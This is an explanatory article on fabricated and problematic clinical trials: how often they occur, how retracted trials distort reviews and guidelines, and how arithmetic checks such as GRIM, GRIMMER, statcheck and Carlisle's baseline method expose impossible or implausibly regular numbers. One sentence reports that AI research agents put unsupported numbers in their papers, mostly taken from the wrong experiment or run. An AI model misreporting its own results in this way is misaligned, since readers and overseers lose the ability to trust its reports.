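# Can language models detect fabricated clinical trial data in the documents they are given?

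## What is a fabricated trial, and how often does a reader meet one?

A randomised controlled trial assigns participants to treatments by chance and then compares their outcomes. Because the assignment is random, the treatment is the most likely cause of any large difference between the groups at the end, so medicine relies on trials more than on any other kind of study. Systematic reviews gather all the trials on a question and usually pool their results. Guideline committees use these reviews to write the guidelines that doctors follow.

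Some published trials report data that nobody collected, or that somebody altered afterwards. Editors and reviewers have ways of spotting these trials, but most are slow. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have started to answer medical questions and summarise evidence from trial reports that a user or a search tool supplies. If a model treats an invented trial as real, it passes the invented result on to the user, but casting doubt on every trial would not help the user either. How much suspicion is reasonable depends on what a reader can see in a trial report and on how common fabricated trials are.

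### What a trial report contains

Most reports give a registration number, which leads to an entry in a public registry such as ClinicalTrials.gov. The investigators should have declared their planned sample size and main outcome there before recruiting anyone. The report also shows, often in a diagram, how many people joined, dropped out and reached the final analysis. The baseline table describes each group before treatment, with figures such as average age, average weight and the share who smoke. The outcomes follow, with the statistical tests that compare the groups.

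Nearly all the numbers in these parts are summary data, meaning averages, standard deviations (a measure of spread), counts and p-values (the probability of a difference at least this large if chance alone were at work). They are calculated from the individual participant data, a spreadsheet with one row for each person and one column for each thing measured, very little of which appears in the report. John Carlisle, an anaesthetist in Torquay and an editor of the journal *Anaesthesia*, compared the two in *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia* (Carlisle, 2020). He wrote that a paper typically reports five baseline variables with ten means and standard deviations, while the spreadsheets that authors sent him had a median of 4,559 cells. Inventing a trial on paper therefore takes a few dozen believable figures, but inventing the spreadsheet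 takes thousands, and people who have to produce one tend to copy and paste.

### Fabrication, falsification and honest error

Fabricating data means making them up, while falsifying data means changing or leaving out real data. The US Office of Research Integrity counts both as research misconduct, along with plagiarism, but excludes unintended error. *Checklist to assess Trustworthiness in RAndomised Controlled Trials (TRACT checklist)* (Mol, Lai and colleagues, 2023) quotes this definition.

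The difference between fabrication and error lies in the author's intent, which a reader can seldom see. An impossible standard deviation may come from a forger, or from an author who typed the standard error by mistake. Even the full records do not always show who did what. In one of Carlisle's cases, a spreadsheet contained repeated runs of numbers, and the authors said that an uncredited medical student had made the data up.

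People who screen trials for reviews therefore tend to avoid the word fraud. Cochrane, the international network that produces systematic reviews, uses the term "problematic studies" for those "where there are serious questions about the trustworthiness of the data or findings". In *INSPECT-SR*, a screening tool built on that definition, Wilkinson, Heal and colleagues (2025) stress that concerns about a trial are not an accusation of misconduct. Every fabricated trial is problematic, but a trial can also be problematic because honest researchers merged two spreadsheets badly, and its result is no safer to use than a fabricated one.

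Trustworthiness is also separate from sound design, since anyone can describe a flawless design for a trial that never took place. Bramley, Hulman and Wanstall (2024), in *Risk of bias and problematic trials*, ran Cochrane's standard tool for design flaws on 62 suspect manuscripts. The tool gave its worst rating to 12 of the 35 manuscripts with fatal problems (34%) and 12 of the 27 with milder ones (44%), so a reader who checked only the design would have judged the milder group to be worse.

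### What a language model gets to see

A trial report can reach a model when a user uploads the PDF, when a retrieval system searches a database and inserts passages that resemble the question into the prompt, or when the model searches the web and opens the journal's page, which may show only the abstract. The model receives text, sometimes with the tables intact, but almost never the participant records. Those records are seldom public. Of 209 manuscripts that Bramley and colleagues examined, 175 offered no access to data, 28 offered access on request and six had open data.

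A model usually works from summary data alone, and how useful its checks are depends on their sensitivity, their specificity and the base rate. Sensitivity is the share of problematic trials that a check flags, and specificity is the share of sound trials that it doesn't flag. The base rate is the share of problematic trials among all those the reader meets. It affects how far to believe a flag, because a check's flags can be mostly right where problematic trials are common but mostly wrong where they are rare.

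### Carlisle's count at *Anaesthesia*

The best-known attempt to estimate how often trials are fabricated comes from Carlisle's own journal. Between February 2017 and March 2020, he assessed all 526 trials submitted to it. He tested whether the baseline figures were consistent with random allocation, and compared each manuscript with its protocol and with the authors' other papers. When he had a trial's spreadsheet, he also searched it for duplicated blocks, impossible values and wrong calculations.

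Carlisle called data false whether or not the authors knew about it. He called a trial a "zombie" if it had so much false data that he would have expected a retraction had the problem come to light after publication. The label covers incompetence as well as lying, and it does not mean that somebody invented the whole trial. Later writers have sometimes taken it to mean that. Mol and colleagues, for example, describe the zombies as "entirely fabricated", which is more than Carlisle claimed.

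| Trials submitted to *Anaesthesia* | Number | False data | Zombie |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 526 | 73 (14%) | 43 (8%) |
| Without participant records | 373 | 6 (2%) | 3 (1%) |
| With participant records | 153 | 67 (44%) | 40 (26%) |
| Records requested before March 2019 | 16 | 8 (50%) | 5 (31%) |
| Records requested from March 2019 | 137 | 59 (43%) | 35 (26%) |

The gap between 1% and 26% has two possible explanations. Records may reveal fabrication that can't be seen in the manuscript, or Carlisle may have asked for records mainly when something already seemed wrong. Until early 2019 the journal requested spreadsheets only for trials that had aroused suspicion, for instance through copied text, odd baseline figures or an author's history. After that it asked routinely, but only authors in the seven countries that submitted the most manuscripts: Egypt, mainland China, India, Iran, Japan,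 South Korea and Turkey. In an accompanying editorial, *Hundreds of thousands of zombie randomised trials circulate among us*, Ioannidis (2020) called the 153 trials "a biased, select sample".

The last two rows of the table help a little here. If suspicion about particular manuscripts explained the high rates, they should have fallen sharply once the journal began requesting data by country, but the rate of false data fell only from 50% to 43%. Sixteen trials are very few, though, and the journal was still selecting which trials to check. Carlisle's breakdown by country also shows that, in the final year, he saw records for 29 trials from outside the seven countries. Twelve had false data, and only one was a zombie. Some of these trials had presumably looked good, since Bramley and colleagues report that the journal was by then also requesting records for every trial it had provisionally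 accepted. These small numbers suggest that lesser faults can be found in trials from almost anywhere if someone checks the spreadsheets, while the 26% rate for fatal faults probably depends a good deal on which trials he checked.

The counts are also uncertain because they depend on Carlisle's judgement. He was more likely to call a trial a zombie if its authors had submitted one before, and he wondered whether his expectations had inflated the counts for China and Egypt. Ioannidis notes that nobody measured whether a second assessor would have agreed with him.

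It is still hard to doubt that records reveal more, because some verdicts changed when the records arrived. Carlisle edited one trial through five revisions, and the journal published it in March 2019. Only afterwards did he receive the authors' spreadsheet, which had 536 rows and 91 columns. When he sorted the rows by age, height and weight, he found copied segments. He spent more than 24 hours on the spreadsheet. Bramley and colleagues reviewed 209 submissions from the last year of the same series and found that all 35 with fatal problems were trials with records. The problematic trials tended to have fewer authors, and every one came from a single centre, but nothing in the manuscripts reliably separated them from the rest.

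Carlisle caught three zombies among the 373 trials without records. One reported 32 percentages of patients, all with even numerators, another had 21 wrong p-values out of 23, and the third had copied its data and graphs from a published paper. Nobody knows how many he missed. If these trials contained zombies at only a quarter of the rate he found in the others, there would have been about 24, and he caught one in eight. A language model given a PDF also lacks the records, although it can check more of the arithmetic than most people would have the patience for.

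Ioannidis thinks that even the rates found with records are too low, because careful forgers would escape detection when their spreadsheets were checked. He applied the rates for the seven countries to the trials in the World Health Organization's registry, added an allowance for unregistered trials, and estimated that those countries alone account for 100,000 to 200,000 zombie trials. The allowance is a guess, and some of the rates are based on very few trials. Three of four trials from Iran were false, as were all seven from Egypt. The estimate is a reason to look harder for such trials, but it is of little use as a base rate.

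These trials were also submissions, whereas readers mostly see published trials, and peer review stops some of the bad ones, at least for a while. Carlisle later found that 24 of the trials with false data had been published, 15 of them zombies. Three of the 24 had appeared in *Anaesthesia* itself, two of them after the authors had corrected what seemed to be honest mistakes.

### Trials already inside Cochrane reviews

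A second estimate uses published trials that expert reviewers had already accepted. In *Trustworthiness assessment as an inclusion criterion for systematic reviews*, Weeks, Cuthbert and Alfirevic (2023) screened the 374 trials in 18 reviews from Cochrane's pregnancy and childbirth group, all on nutrition during and after pregnancy. Their tool covers research governance (registration, ethics approval, willingness to share data), baseline figures, whether the trial could have happened as described, and whether the results are believable.

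On the first pass 128 trials failed. Three of them carried a retraction or a formal expression of concern. The group tried to contact the authors of the other 125, making at least two attempts over three months or more. It found no working address for 18 and got no reply from 39. Authors of 43 trials did answer, and their answers cleared 35. In the end the group excluded three trials and moved 90 to a category called "awaiting classification", 93 in all, or 25%. (The figure of 95 also circulates, through Shivantha, Au and colleagues (2025), in *Publishers' Response to Post‐Publication Concerns About Clinical Research in Women's Health*.)

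This 25% and Carlisle's 26% measure different things, although Weeks and colleagues call them comparable. Carlisle's figure is the share of manuscripts, in a selected group, whose records one expert thought fatally flawed. The pregnancy group's figure is the share of published trials that were not shown to be trustworthy. Typical failings were a missing registration for a trial submitted in or after 2010, or a gap of under six months between the end of the trial and its publication. Ten trials failed only because there was too little information, usually just an abstract or a poster. Weeks and colleagues deliberately put the burden of proof on the researchers, which is defensible for a review but a poor way to count fabrications. Four in five of the authors who replied could clear their trial.

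Shivantha and colleagues conclude from such figures that at least a quarter of the trials behind clinical practice are untrustworthy. They add that a recent guideline on polycystic ovary syndrome left out 45% of eligible trials for failing its trustworthiness criteria. A quarter may be fair for women's health under strict criteria, but it is harder to justify for medicine as a whole. All 35 fatally flawed trials in the series that Bramley and colleagues studied had a single centre and no more than 500 participants, so untrustworthy trials are probably much rarer among large multicentre heart trials than among small single-hospital trials of fertility drugs. No survey has yet measured the mix of trials that users give to language models.

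### What happens when nobody notices

Removing the doubtful trials changed 14 of the 18 pregnancy group reviews, six of them in ways the group considered clinically important.

In a much larger study known as VITALITY, *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025) identified 1,330 retracted trials and found 847 systematic reviews that included them. They reproduced 3,902 of the pooled analyses in those reviews, then reran each without the retracted trials. The direction of the effect reversed in 8.4% of the analyses, statistical significance appeared or disappeared in 16.0%, and the size of the effect changed by more than half in 15.7%. Analyses that pooled few trials were affected most.

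One of their examples is a 2006 review of drugs for nausea after surgery, whose lead author was Carlisle himself. It pooled 19 trials comparing droperidol with granisetron, and patients on droperidol appeared 36% more likely to feel sick. Without the retracted trials, only three remained, and they showed no clear difference.

Xu and colleagues also found 157 guideline documents that drew on the 68 most badly affected reviews. That number somewhat overstates the damage, because a guideline can cite a review without using the distorted result; the guideline that cited the droperidol comparison did not use it. Retraction is also an imperfect stand-in for fabrication, because only about 71% of the retractions involved a problem with the data. But the study leaves out every fabricated trial that no journal has retracted, which is probably the larger error.

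Checking for retraction notices would have prevented part of this. About 38% of the affected reviews came out after at least one of their trials had been retracted. The rest came out before, and the French research centre CRESS reports a similar pattern in leading general medical journals, where 74% of 50 affected reviews predated the retraction. Retraction notices come late. Shivantha and colleagues wrote to editors and publishers about 891 suspect papers, mostly in women's health, and by April 2024 only 30% had received a decision. They put the median wait at 38 months. Of the papers with a decision, 86% were retracted or given an expression of concern.

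Bad trial data can spread quickly, as happened with ivermectin. In 2020 and 2021, several small trials suggested that this cheap antiparasitic drug prevented deaths from COVID-19. One of the most influential was an Egyptian preprint that reported a very large benefit. The preprint server withdrew it in July 2021 after Jack Lawrence, a student in London, and others found copied text in it and duplicated patients in its data file. By then, reviewers had pooled its summary figures with those of other trials. Andrew Hill and colleagues, whose pooled analysis had shown better survival, later repeated the analysis without the suspect and weakly conducted trials, and the apparent benefit largely disappeared.

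The Fetal Pillow is an inflatable balloon that lifts a baby's head out of the mother's pelvis before an emergency caesarean. In January 2023 its maker announced that NICE, which issues guidance to the health service in England, had recommended it for use under standard arrangements (*Fetal Pillow Recommended for Use During Cesarean Sections*, in the trade magazine Medical Design & Development). Five months later NICE (2023) noted that a journal had retracted a 2016 paper its committee had relied on, and sent the guidance back for discussion. Another journal retracted *Does elevating the fetal head prior to delivery using a fetal pillow* (Seal, Dey and colleagues, 2014), an earlier, non-randomised study of the device, after neither the authors nor their institution produced any original data.

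The revision, NICE's *Balloon disimpaction of the baby's head at emergency caesarean* (2025), restricts the balloon to formal research studies, though centres that already use it may continue. According to Shivantha and colleagues, the change came five years after someone first raised concerns about the trial. NICE saw no major safety problem with the device but no longer had good evidence that it helps.

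## Which reported numbers can be shown to be impossible?

Arithmetic alone can show that some numbers in a printed report are impossible. If 20 people each gave a whole-number answer, their average must be a multiple of 0.05, so any other reported value is an error. Such checks need neither medical knowledge nor the participant records, and a computer can run them instantly. But each check is valid only under certain conditions, and honest reports fail these checks surprisingly often.

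### Means of whole numbers

*The GRIM test* (Brown and Heathers, 2016) describes the simplest check. GRIM stands for Granularity-Related Inconsistency of Means, and it works on anything recorded in whole numbers, such as a pain score from 0 to 10. The scores add up to a whole number, so their mean, which is that total divided by the number of people, n, must be a multiple of 1/n.

Suppose a report gives a mean pain score of 3.47 for 20 people, each scored in whole points. Their total must be a whole number, so the possible means are 0.05 apart. A total of 69 gives a mean of 3.45 and a total of 70 gives 3.50. Rounding can't explain the reported 3.47, because a mean that rounds to 3.47 must lie between 3.465 and 3.475, which would require a total between 69.3 and 69.5.

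GRIM's ability to catch false means depends on the size of the group and the number of decimal places reported. Two decimal places allow 100 different endings, from .00 to .99, but a group of 20 people can produce only 20 of them. A mean made up without checking which endings are possible therefore has about an 80% chance of failing. With 75 people the chance is 25%, but a paper with several wrong means is more likely to have at least one fail. Brown and Heathers calculate that six mistyped means from groups of 75 would all pass only 18% of the time. With 100 people or more, every ending is possible, so no mean can fail. If the report gives only one decimal place, the same is true with 10 people or more.

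Many trials have groups small enough for GRIM to test if means are reported to two decimal places. *Distribution of combined p-values for baseline variables* (2026) surveyed 568 trials and found a median of 102 participants, or about 50 per group in a two-group trial. Barnett (2023), in *Automated detection of over- and under-dispersion in baseline tables*, modelled group sizes on a large sample of published trials, which gave a median of 37. Baseline tables often round more heavily, though, and GRIM is useless for nearly all groups of these sizes when means have only one decimal place, as they did in Barnett's simulations of realistic tables.

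The mean must also come from one whole number per person, and n must count only the people who answered. Either condition can easily fail. If the 3.47 averages three questions per person, there are 60 answers instead of 20, and 208/60 rounds to 3.47. If one of the 20 people skipped the question and the report doesn't mention it, a correct mean of 66/19, which also rounds to 3.47, will look impossible.

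*Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience* (2026) describes how critics have made this mistake. One dispute concerned experiments on whether men can smell sexual arousal in women. A critic treated each attractiveness score as a single rating and found several impossible means. The researchers replied that each score averaged two or three ratings, which made the denominator larger and some of those means possible. Age causes similar problems because some researchers record it in completed years and others calculate it from the date of birth. Spreadsheets can also cause errors because they often print 3.40 as 3.4, and for 16 people a mean of 3.4 is possible but 3.40 is not.

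The result can depend on how exact halves are rounded. The same commentary discusses a trial of relaxation for people with cancer, which reported mean self-esteem scores of 5.67 and 5.77 in groups of 40. The nearest totals, 227 and 231, give means of exactly 5.675 and 5.775. Under the usual convention these round up to 5.68 and 5.78, so both reported means fail. Brown and Heathers allow such values to round either way, so both pass. The journal later retracted the trial after concerns about its data and p-values. The stricter rule therefore flagged an unreliable report, but a harmless rounding habit could have produced the same two figures.

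### Standard deviations of whole numbers

The standard deviation (SD) of a set of whole numbers can also take only certain values. Anaya (2016), in *The GRIMMER test*, found the pattern by computing very large numbers of them. In *Analytic-GRIMMER* (2018), Aurélien Allard reached what appears to be an equivalent check with school algebra. Square each person's score and add up the squares. The usual formula for the SD is then:

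SD² = (sum of squares − n × mean²) / (n − 1)

Rearranging it gives:

sum of squares = (n − 1) × SD² + n × mean²

If every value in a dataset is a whole number, the sum of their squares must be one too. Suppose a paper reports a mean of 3.45 and an SD of 1.20 for a group of 20. The mean passes GRIM because it gives a total of 69. The sum of squares is 20 × 3.45² + 19 × SD², and the first term is 238.05. The unrounded SD must be between 1.195 and 1.205, so the second term is between 27.13 and 27.59. The sum is therefore between 265.18 and 265.64. That range contains no whole number, so 20 whole numbers cannot have this mean and SD.

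Allard adds the condition that the sum of squares must be odd whenever the total is odd, because a whole number and its square are either both odd or both even. The total here is 69, so this also rules out an SD of 1.21, which would need a sum of squares of 266. The nearest SDs this group could have are 1.19 and 1.23.

Allard tested about 11 million combinations of mean, SD and group size, for groups of 5 to 50 people. GRIM ruled out 76% of them, and the SD check ruled out another 12%. He also simulated 100,000 samples of whole numbers that met the conditions for the check, and there were no false alarms.

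GRIMMER has the same requirements as GRIM, and its result also depends on the formula used to calculate the SD. Some software divides by n instead of n − 1, which would make an SD of 1.20 possible in the example, because the sum of squares could be 267. *Statistical heartburn* checked four papers from Cornell University's Food and Brand Lab about pizza. Nearly all the figures came from groups of under 100 and had two decimal places, which suits both tests well, but the investigators still had to assume that every SD was calculated with n − 1.

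A wrong label does more damage because it can make a real trial look invented. Authors sometimes label the standard error as the SD, or the reverse. The standard error describes the uncertainty of the mean and equals the SD divided by the square root of n, so for 20 people with an SD of 1.19, it is 0.27. If 0.27 were reported as the SD of whole-number scores with a mean of 3.45, it would be impossible, because the least spread-out set of 20 such scores, eleven 3s and nine 4s, has an SD of 0.51.

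Experienced researchers also mistake standard errors for standard deviations (SDs). Sandercock (2024), in *The Standard Error/Standard Deviation Mix-Up*, cites a review in which this was the most common statistical error in meta-analyses, the calculations that pool trial results. *With Great Power Comes Great Responsibility* covers highly cited meta-analyses of strength training and lists 22 unusually large effects, 13 of which arose because reviewers used a standard error as an SD.

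### P-values that do not match their tests

A p-value can be calculated from the test statistic and the degrees of freedom, a number that usually depends on the sample size. If a report prints all three, readers can check whether they agree. Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2015), in *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*, checked a quarter of a million results this way with a program called statcheck. The program converts an article to plain text, searches for results in American Psychological Association (APA) style, such as "t(28) = 2.0, p < .05", and recalculates each p-value. It marks any disagreement as an inconsistency, or as a "gross" inconsistency if the printed and recalculated values fall on opposite sides of 0.05, the usual threshold for statistical significance.

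Statcheck allows for rounding. In the example, it accepts the printed result because a t printed as 2.0 could have been rounded from 2.05, which gives a p-value of 0.0498 with 28 degrees of freedom. A t of exactly 2.0 gives 0.055, which seems to contradict the printed result.

Other mismatches have innocent causes that are harder to allow for. A one-sided test can halve the p-value, and a correction for running many tests raises it. Statcheck searches the article for terms such as "one-tailed", but it doesn't account for corrections. It also counts "p = .000" as an error, since a p-value can't be exactly zero, and this produced 11 of its 56 flags in a validation sample. If a misplaced decimal point turns an F statistic of 12.03 into 1.203, a significant result looks like a false claim of significance.

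Estimates of statcheck's accuracy differ widely. In a critique, *Sources of false positives and false negatives in the STATCHECK algorithm*, Schmidt (2016) calculated from the developers' validation data that 60% of statcheck's flags were correct and that it caught 52% of the real errors. *The replication crisis has led to positive structural, procedural, and community changes* cites validation studies in which statcheck caught more than 83% of errors. In *Fidelity of Statistical Reporting in 10 Years of Cyber Security User Studies* (2020), 29 of its 34 flags were correct, and it missed no errors among the 252 tests it could read.

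Much of the disagreement probably concerns the results that statcheck doesn't read, because the program can correctly judge most of the results it does read and still miss half the errors in a set of papers. Schmidt's sample of 1,120 tests included 435 that statcheck failed to recognise, and Schmidt counted the errors among them as misses. Böschen (2024), in *statcheck is flawed by design and no valid spell checker*, lists 21 ways of writing a result that the program overlooks, such as using a semicolon in place of a comma.

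For clinical trials, the reporting format is the bigger obstacle. Nuijten and colleagues found that few journals outside psychology use APA style, and trial reports often print a p-value with no test statistic, so a checker usually has to recompute the p-value from the means, SDs and group sizes, or from the counts. Carlisle identified one of the trials he called "zombies" this way.

Bolland, Avenell and Grey (2025), in *Accuracy and distribution of baseline categorical variables and p-values*, did the same for the baseline tables of 167 trials in four spine research journals, using figures that another team had extracted. The data didn't show which test each trial had used, so they tried several tests and accepted a p-value if any reproduced it. No test they tried reproduced 172 of the 522 p-values (33%). Many mismatches were small, and half of those they measured in the main analysis were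 about 0.05 or less.

Outcome results are harder to recompute than baseline tables. Authors often adjust the comparison for differences at the start of the trial, or use a rank-based test because the data are skewed, and a reader can't reproduce either result from the printed means. A standard error mislabelled as an SD also makes the recomputed test statistic too large, by a factor of five in groups of 25.

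### Percentages, head counts and eligibility limits

GRIM also works on percentages, because the share of people who smoke is the mean of a column of ones and zeros. A percentage with one decimal place is a fraction with three, so the check can work for groups of up to 1,000. Brown and Heathers give the example of 29.1% of 847 people, which is impossible because 246 people are 29.0% and 247 are 29.2%. But if one person's answer is missing, 246 out of 846 is 29.1%, and the only fault is that the report left out the denominator. Mismatches can also occur because some authors always round down. In *Immunotherapy and Cannabis*, researchers who found many mismatches in earlier cancer reports suggested this as a possible cause and said they were not alleging anything improper.

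Counts in a table should add up to the number of people in the trial. Bolland and colleagues found that the counts for 51 of 929 baseline variables (5.5%) in the spine trials did not. For 40 of these variables the counts fell short, as they would if data were missing. For the other 11 they exceeded the total, as in a trial of 43 people with nine smokers and 38 non-smokers. Only an excess is impossible, and even that may be an error by the team that copied the numbers out of the articles. A language model that misreads one cell of a table would raise the same false alarm.

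The numbers in the flow diagram should add up too. Every randomised participant should appear later as analysed, lost or excluded. Apparent gaps often arise because some outcomes have more missing data than others, or because the investigators left out people who never started treatment. A reader can call the numbers contradictory only if the trial report makes clear which participants each number covers.

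Eligibility criteria set limits as well. If a trial admits people aged 18 to 40, a 43-year-old in the results contradicts the stated criteria. Even without individual ages, the mean and SD sometimes reveal a breach. The spread is greatest when everyone is at one limit or the other, so the variance (the SD squared) can't exceed (mean − minimum) × (maximum − mean) × n/(n − 1). For 20 people in this trial with a mean age of 39, the SD can't exceed 4.7, so a reported SD of 6.0 is impossible. The *GRIMMER_test* function for the statistics software R has optional settings for the minimum and maximum.

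This check depends on reading the criteria as the investigators did. If "up to 40" included anyone who had not yet turned 41, and the investigators calculated ages from dates of birth, the maximum SD rises to 6.6, so an SD of 6.0 is possible. A value outside the limits may also be accurate, because trials sometimes change their criteria partway through, admit a few people by mistake, or measure blood pressure once for eligibility and again at the start of treatment.

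### How often papers fail

Surveys of published papers give a rough idea of how many fail at least one check.

| Check | Papers | Share that failed at least once |
|---|---|---|
| GRIM (Brown and Heathers) | 71 psychology papers with testable means | 51% |
| P-value against its test statistic (Nuijten and colleagues) | 16,695 psychology papers | 50% (gross errors: 13%) |
| P-value against its test statistic (earlier study listed by Nuijten and colleagues) | 44 medical papers | 32% |
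| Baseline p-value against the counts (Bolland and colleagues) | 166 spine trials | 37% |
| Baseline counts against the number of participants (Bolland and colleagues) | 167 spine trials | 19% |

Nobody established that all these papers were honest, but fabrication would have to be extremely common to explain the inconsistencies in half of the psychology papers. The share of papers with an inconsistency also depends on how many numbers in each paper can be checked. About one in ten individual p-values in the psychology papers was inconsistent, and one in 70 was grossly so, so a paper with 20 p-values has many chances to contain an inconsistent one. The medical sample is small and the spine trials come from only four journals, so neither gives a dependable rate for trials in general.

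Brown and Heathers also requested the data for the 21 worst papers. They were able to check nine and found real reporting errors in all of them. In six, the reported sample size didn't match the number of people used to calculate at least some of the means, usually because of missing answers or exclusions. Another team had selected the wrong cells in a spreadsheet formula. Brown and Heathers thought one of the nine papers was probably bad enough to retract, but none of the causes they describe was fabrication. They had also raised one false alarm by mistaking a multi-item scale for a single question. The teams behind the other 12 papers refused, did not reply or never sent the data, and any serious misconduct may well be in those papers.

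### What an impossible number proves

When the conditions hold, an impossible number proves that the report contains an error, but not where the error is or how it got there. The mean, the sample size, the description of the scale or the label on the column could each be wrong. Crone and Green (2025), in *Tools of the data detective*, a review of methods for detecting fabrication, stress that an anomaly alone is not enough to conclude misconduct. Bolland and colleagues argue that only an investigation can distinguish fraud from honest error.

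Suppose that five trials in every 100 were fabricated and that all five contained a p-value nobody could reproduce. If genuine trials contained such p-values as often as the spine trials did, about 35 of the other 95 would have one too. A reader who concluded that every trial with such a p-value was fabricated would be wrong seven times out of eight.

An impossible mean is more suspicious when the test statistic matches it. Brown and Heathers give the example of two groups of 44 with means of 5.36 and 4.77 and a t statistic of 2.31. If the author mistypes the first mean as 5.63, it fails GRIM and no longer matches the t statistic, because the printed means would give 3.36. This mismatch suggests a typing error. If the report also printed 3.36, somebody may have chosen the means first and entered them into an online calculator. Even then, the explanation could be a wrong sample size, since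 real means and a real t statistic would still roughly agree.

When deciding whether to rely on a trial, the cause of an error may matter less than its consequences. An error in a baseline percentage can be trivial, but a wrong SD for the main outcome can change the trial's weight in a meta-analysis. INSPECT-SR therefore includes checks on the results, but people may need help to run them. *A survey of experts to identify methods to detect problematic studies* (Wilkinson, Heal and colleagues, 2024) found that many of its 71 respondents were unfamiliar with statistical checks on the list, although all had experience of assessing suspect research.

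A report that passes every check may still be false. Anyone who invents a full spreadsheet and lets software calculate the results will get means, SDs and p-values that agree with each other. A serious but honest mistake, such as swapping the codes for drug and placebo (an example from Wilkinson and colleagues), can also leave the numbers consistent. Real numbers can also be reported for the wrong result. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) traced numbers in papers written by AI research agents back to the agents' own files. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in those files but came from a different experiment, measure or run.

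## Which patterns are too regular or too odd to come from chance?

A trial report can be hard to believe as a whole even when every number in it is possible. Random allocation leaves the groups slightly different at the start, and statisticians can calculate how much difference to expect. People who invent data often misjudge this, typically by making the groups too similar. Checks for such patterns give only a probability, so a genuine trial can fail one by chance.

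### What chance does to a baseline table

Carlisle developed the best-known of these checks, which needs only the baseline table. Before treatment, any difference between properly randomised groups comes from chance, which follows known rules. Nobody can predict how far the groups should differ at the end of a trial, because the treatment may have worked.

In a randomized trial, chance alone causes baseline differences between groups, such as a difference in average age. A test of each difference gives a p-value, which should be 0.30 or lower 30% of the time and 0.90 or lower 90% of the time. Over many baseline variables, the p-values should therefore spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1. A cluster near 0 means the groups differ more than chance would predict, and a cluster near 1 means they are more alike than chance would predict.

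If two groups each have 50 people and their ages have an SD of 10 years, the average ages will differ by more than 16 months half the time. A p-value of 0.97 means that they differ by only about four weeks. About one variable in 33 will match at least this closely by chance, so a single such match is unremarkable, but a table in which every row matches this well is much harder to explain by chance.

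### Combining the p-values of one trial

Carlisle first recalculates a p-value for each continuous variable, such as age or height, from the reported means, SDs and group sizes. He uses up to three methods (a t-test, an analysis of variance and a computer simulation) and keeps the result closest to 0.5, which is the least suspicious. He then combines the p-values into one figure for the whole trial.

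Stouffer's method is the usual way to merge them. It turns each p-value into a z-score, its position on the standard bell curve, so that 0.50 becomes 0 and 0.84 becomes about 1. It then adds up the z-scores and divides by the square root of how many there are. Suppose a baseline table gives five p-values: 0.97, 0.95, 0.99, 0.93 and 0.96. The calculation is:

z = (1.88 + 1.64 + 2.33 + 1.48 + 1.75) / √5 = 9.08 / 2.236 = 4.06

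A z-score this high has a one-sided p-value of about 0.00002, so groups this similar should turn up in about one genuine trial in 40,000.

Dividing by √5 is correct only if the five variables are unrelated. Heavy people tend to have large waists, so two groups that match on weight will probably match on waist size too, and the second match adds little evidence against chance. If every pair of z-scores correlates at 0.5, the divisor becomes √(5 + 5 × 4 × 0.5), or √15. The combined z-score falls to 2.34 and the p-value rises to about 0.01, roughly 400 times its previous value. A screen of a few hundred genuine trials should produce several p-values that low by chance.

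However, a correlation of 0.5 between z-scores is a strong assumption. The variables would have to correlate at roughly 0.8 to produce it, because these p-values don't show which group had the higher average, and losing that information weakens the link between them. Weight and waist size might correlate that strongly, but age and blood pressure would not. For most tables, the true answer is between the two calculations, and a reader can't work it out because trial reports seldom print the correlations.

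Stouffer's method also misses some suspicious patterns. Ten p-values between 0.45 and 0.55 would be extremely unlikely by chance, but as Bolland and colleagues point out, they combine to a figure near 0.5, which looks ordinary. Values near 0 and values near 1 can also cancel each other. The method also can't detect fraud in which somebody randomises real people and then alters the outcomes, because the baseline table will be genuine.

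### Honest reasons for a strange result

Rounding can make groups look too alike. Levayer, Chew and colleagues (2023), in *Characteristics of baseline frequency data in spinal RCTs*, give the example of a trial with 200 people in each group, an average age of 50 and an SD of 10. If the journal rounds the average ages to whole numbers, both groups may show the same average, which gives a p-value above 0.99. The chance of this is about 37%, not about 70% as they state, because two averages less than a year apart often round to different whole numbers. Without rounding, the chance of a p-value above 0.99 would be 1%. Carlisle uses simulation to deal with coarsely rounded averages.

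The standard tests work best when values follow a bell curve, so they can be less reliable on skewed data. Length of hospital stay, for example, is skewed because a few patients stay for months. Papers often report medians for such variables, which a checker has to convert into approximate means and SDs. Simulations by Bolland's group suggest that skew has little effect on the p-values, although the conversion may add errors.

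Stratified allocation deliberately makes the groups more alike. For example, investigators might randomise older and younger patients separately so that each group gets the same share of both. The ages will then match more closely than expected by chance, and so may anything related to age.

Mistakes in randomisation can have either effect. The *New England Journal of Medicine* investigates trials whose combined p-value falls below 0.01, so it investigated PREDIMED, a large Spanish trial of the Mediterranean diet with a p-value below 10⁻²¹. The investigators had assigned some members of the same household to the same diet, and at one site they had allocated whole clinics together. The journal retracted the paper and published a corrected version. The participants were real, and Carlisle counts the case as an exception because all the other false data he had detected up to then involved deceit.

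### From one researcher to thousands of trials

The method became known through the case of Yoshitaka Fujii, a Japanese anaesthetist. Other anaesthetists had publicly doubted Fujii's results in 2000, with little effect. In 2012 Carlisle analysed 168 of Fujii's trials and concluded that proper randomisation was very unlikely to have produced their baseline figures. Retraction Watch (2017), a site that tracks withdrawn papers, credits this work with revealing that much of Fujii's research was fraudulent. Journals have retracted 172 of Fujii's papers.

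Carlisle's original calculation was faulty. A 2015 correction reduced the number of Fujii trials with p-values below 0.01 from 86 to 60, out of 158. Chance would have produced one or two, so the correction did not change the conclusion.

The number of trials mattered a great deal. If ten trials by one author each have a combined z-score of 1, none of them stands out, because about one genuine trial in six scores that high. Together they give a z-score of 3.16, and a score that high would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times. Carlisle says it usually takes evidence from several trials to assert that the baseline data are wrong.

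Single trials are much harder to judge. In Carlisle's survey of 5,087 trials, *Data fabrication and other reasons for non-random sampling* (2017), 15.2% of the unretracted trials had p-values within 0.05 of 0 or 1, compared with the 10% expected by chance. Among 72 retracted trials, the share was 43%. The difference is real but inflated, because the method had helped to get some of those trials retracted. A much stricter threshold of one in 10,000 flagged only eight of the 72, seven of them by Fujii, along with 82 trials that had not been retracted.

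Some of those 82 results were too extreme to be ordinary fraud. In 43 unretracted trials the probability was below one in 10¹⁵, and Carlisle concluded that the baseline data could not be correct. Printing a standard error as a standard deviation can produce a probability this small.

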